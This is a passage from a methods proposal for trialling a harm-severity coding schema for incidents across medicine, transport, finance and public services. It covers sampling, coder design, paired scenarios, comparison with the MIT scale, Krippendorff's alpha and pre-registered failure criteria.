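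Some evidence suggests that people can agree on the order of harms even when they disagree about their levels. In *DisaBench*, annotators' median harm ratings for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Those rankings used averages over many prompts, so agreement on the order of individual incidents would probably be lower. Agreement on order might be good enough for choosing which incidents to read first, but it would not justify saying that one incident was twice as bad as another.

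### A trial of the schema

A trial should use about 160 real incidents, with 40 each from medicine, transport, finance and public services. The organisers should choose incidents in each sector that include deaths or other grave harms, milder harms, near misses and cases with missing facts. A purely random sample would contain too few serious cases to test the upper severity levels.

Twelve coders would take part, three from each sector, because people's backgrounds affect their judgment. In *DisaBench*, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories connected with their own disability. The coders would train together on 20 other incidents, then work without seeing each other's answers.

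They would also code 20 short invented scenarios, each in two versions that differ only in the setting. For example, a woman might spend two nights in hospital after a pump error in one version and after a self-driving car crash in the other. Each coder would see only one version, chosen at random. If the schema works, two coders should agree as often when they read different versions as when they read the same one. This is the most direct test of whether a grade means the same thing in different sectors.

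A second group of twelve should grade the same material on the five-level MIT scale. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether the schema was better than what already exists. At ten minutes per case, the two groups would need about 720 hours, plus training.

The main measure would be Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If coders disagreed on 18% of cases and would be expected to disagree on 60% by chance, alpha would be 1 − 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.70. For outcome levels, the organisers should use the ordinal version, which, like weighted kappa, penalises small disagreements less than large ones. They should calculate alpha separately for each type of harm, using only pairs of coders from different sectors.

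Raw agreement and the number of cases at each level should appear beside alpha, because raw agreement and alpha can each mislead on their own. In the English prison study, two sets of family doctors' judgments matched in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was 0.12. Coders could also raise their agreement by choosing "not known" whenever they were unsure, so the organisers should separately measure agreement on whether the level is known and agreement on the level itself.

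Jiao and colleagues cite Krippendorff's usual standards, which are an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. The organisers should publish their definition of failure before the trial starts. The schema would fail if any of these happened:

- alpha for health outcomes was below 0.67, since health should be the easiest type of harm to grade;
- coders who read different versions of a scenario agreed at least 10 percentage points less often than coders who read the same version;
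- coders chose "not known" for the outcome level in more than half of the real incidents;
- agreement was no better than on the MIT scale.

If only money or rights fell below 0.67, the database could keep those entries for individual incidents but should not use them to compare sectors.

This is a demanding standard. The nurses in South Korea, the two MIT reviewers and the people who tested the nine-category index of medication errors all scored below 0.67 on kappa, a measure similar but not identical to alpha. The pharmacists scored above 0.67 after practising together on a narrow task. Coding of health outcomes has a reasonable chance of passing, because a coder only has to find out what treatment somebody received. Coding of rights could easily fail, because coders might disagree about whether a frozen bank account is a lost service or an extra check.
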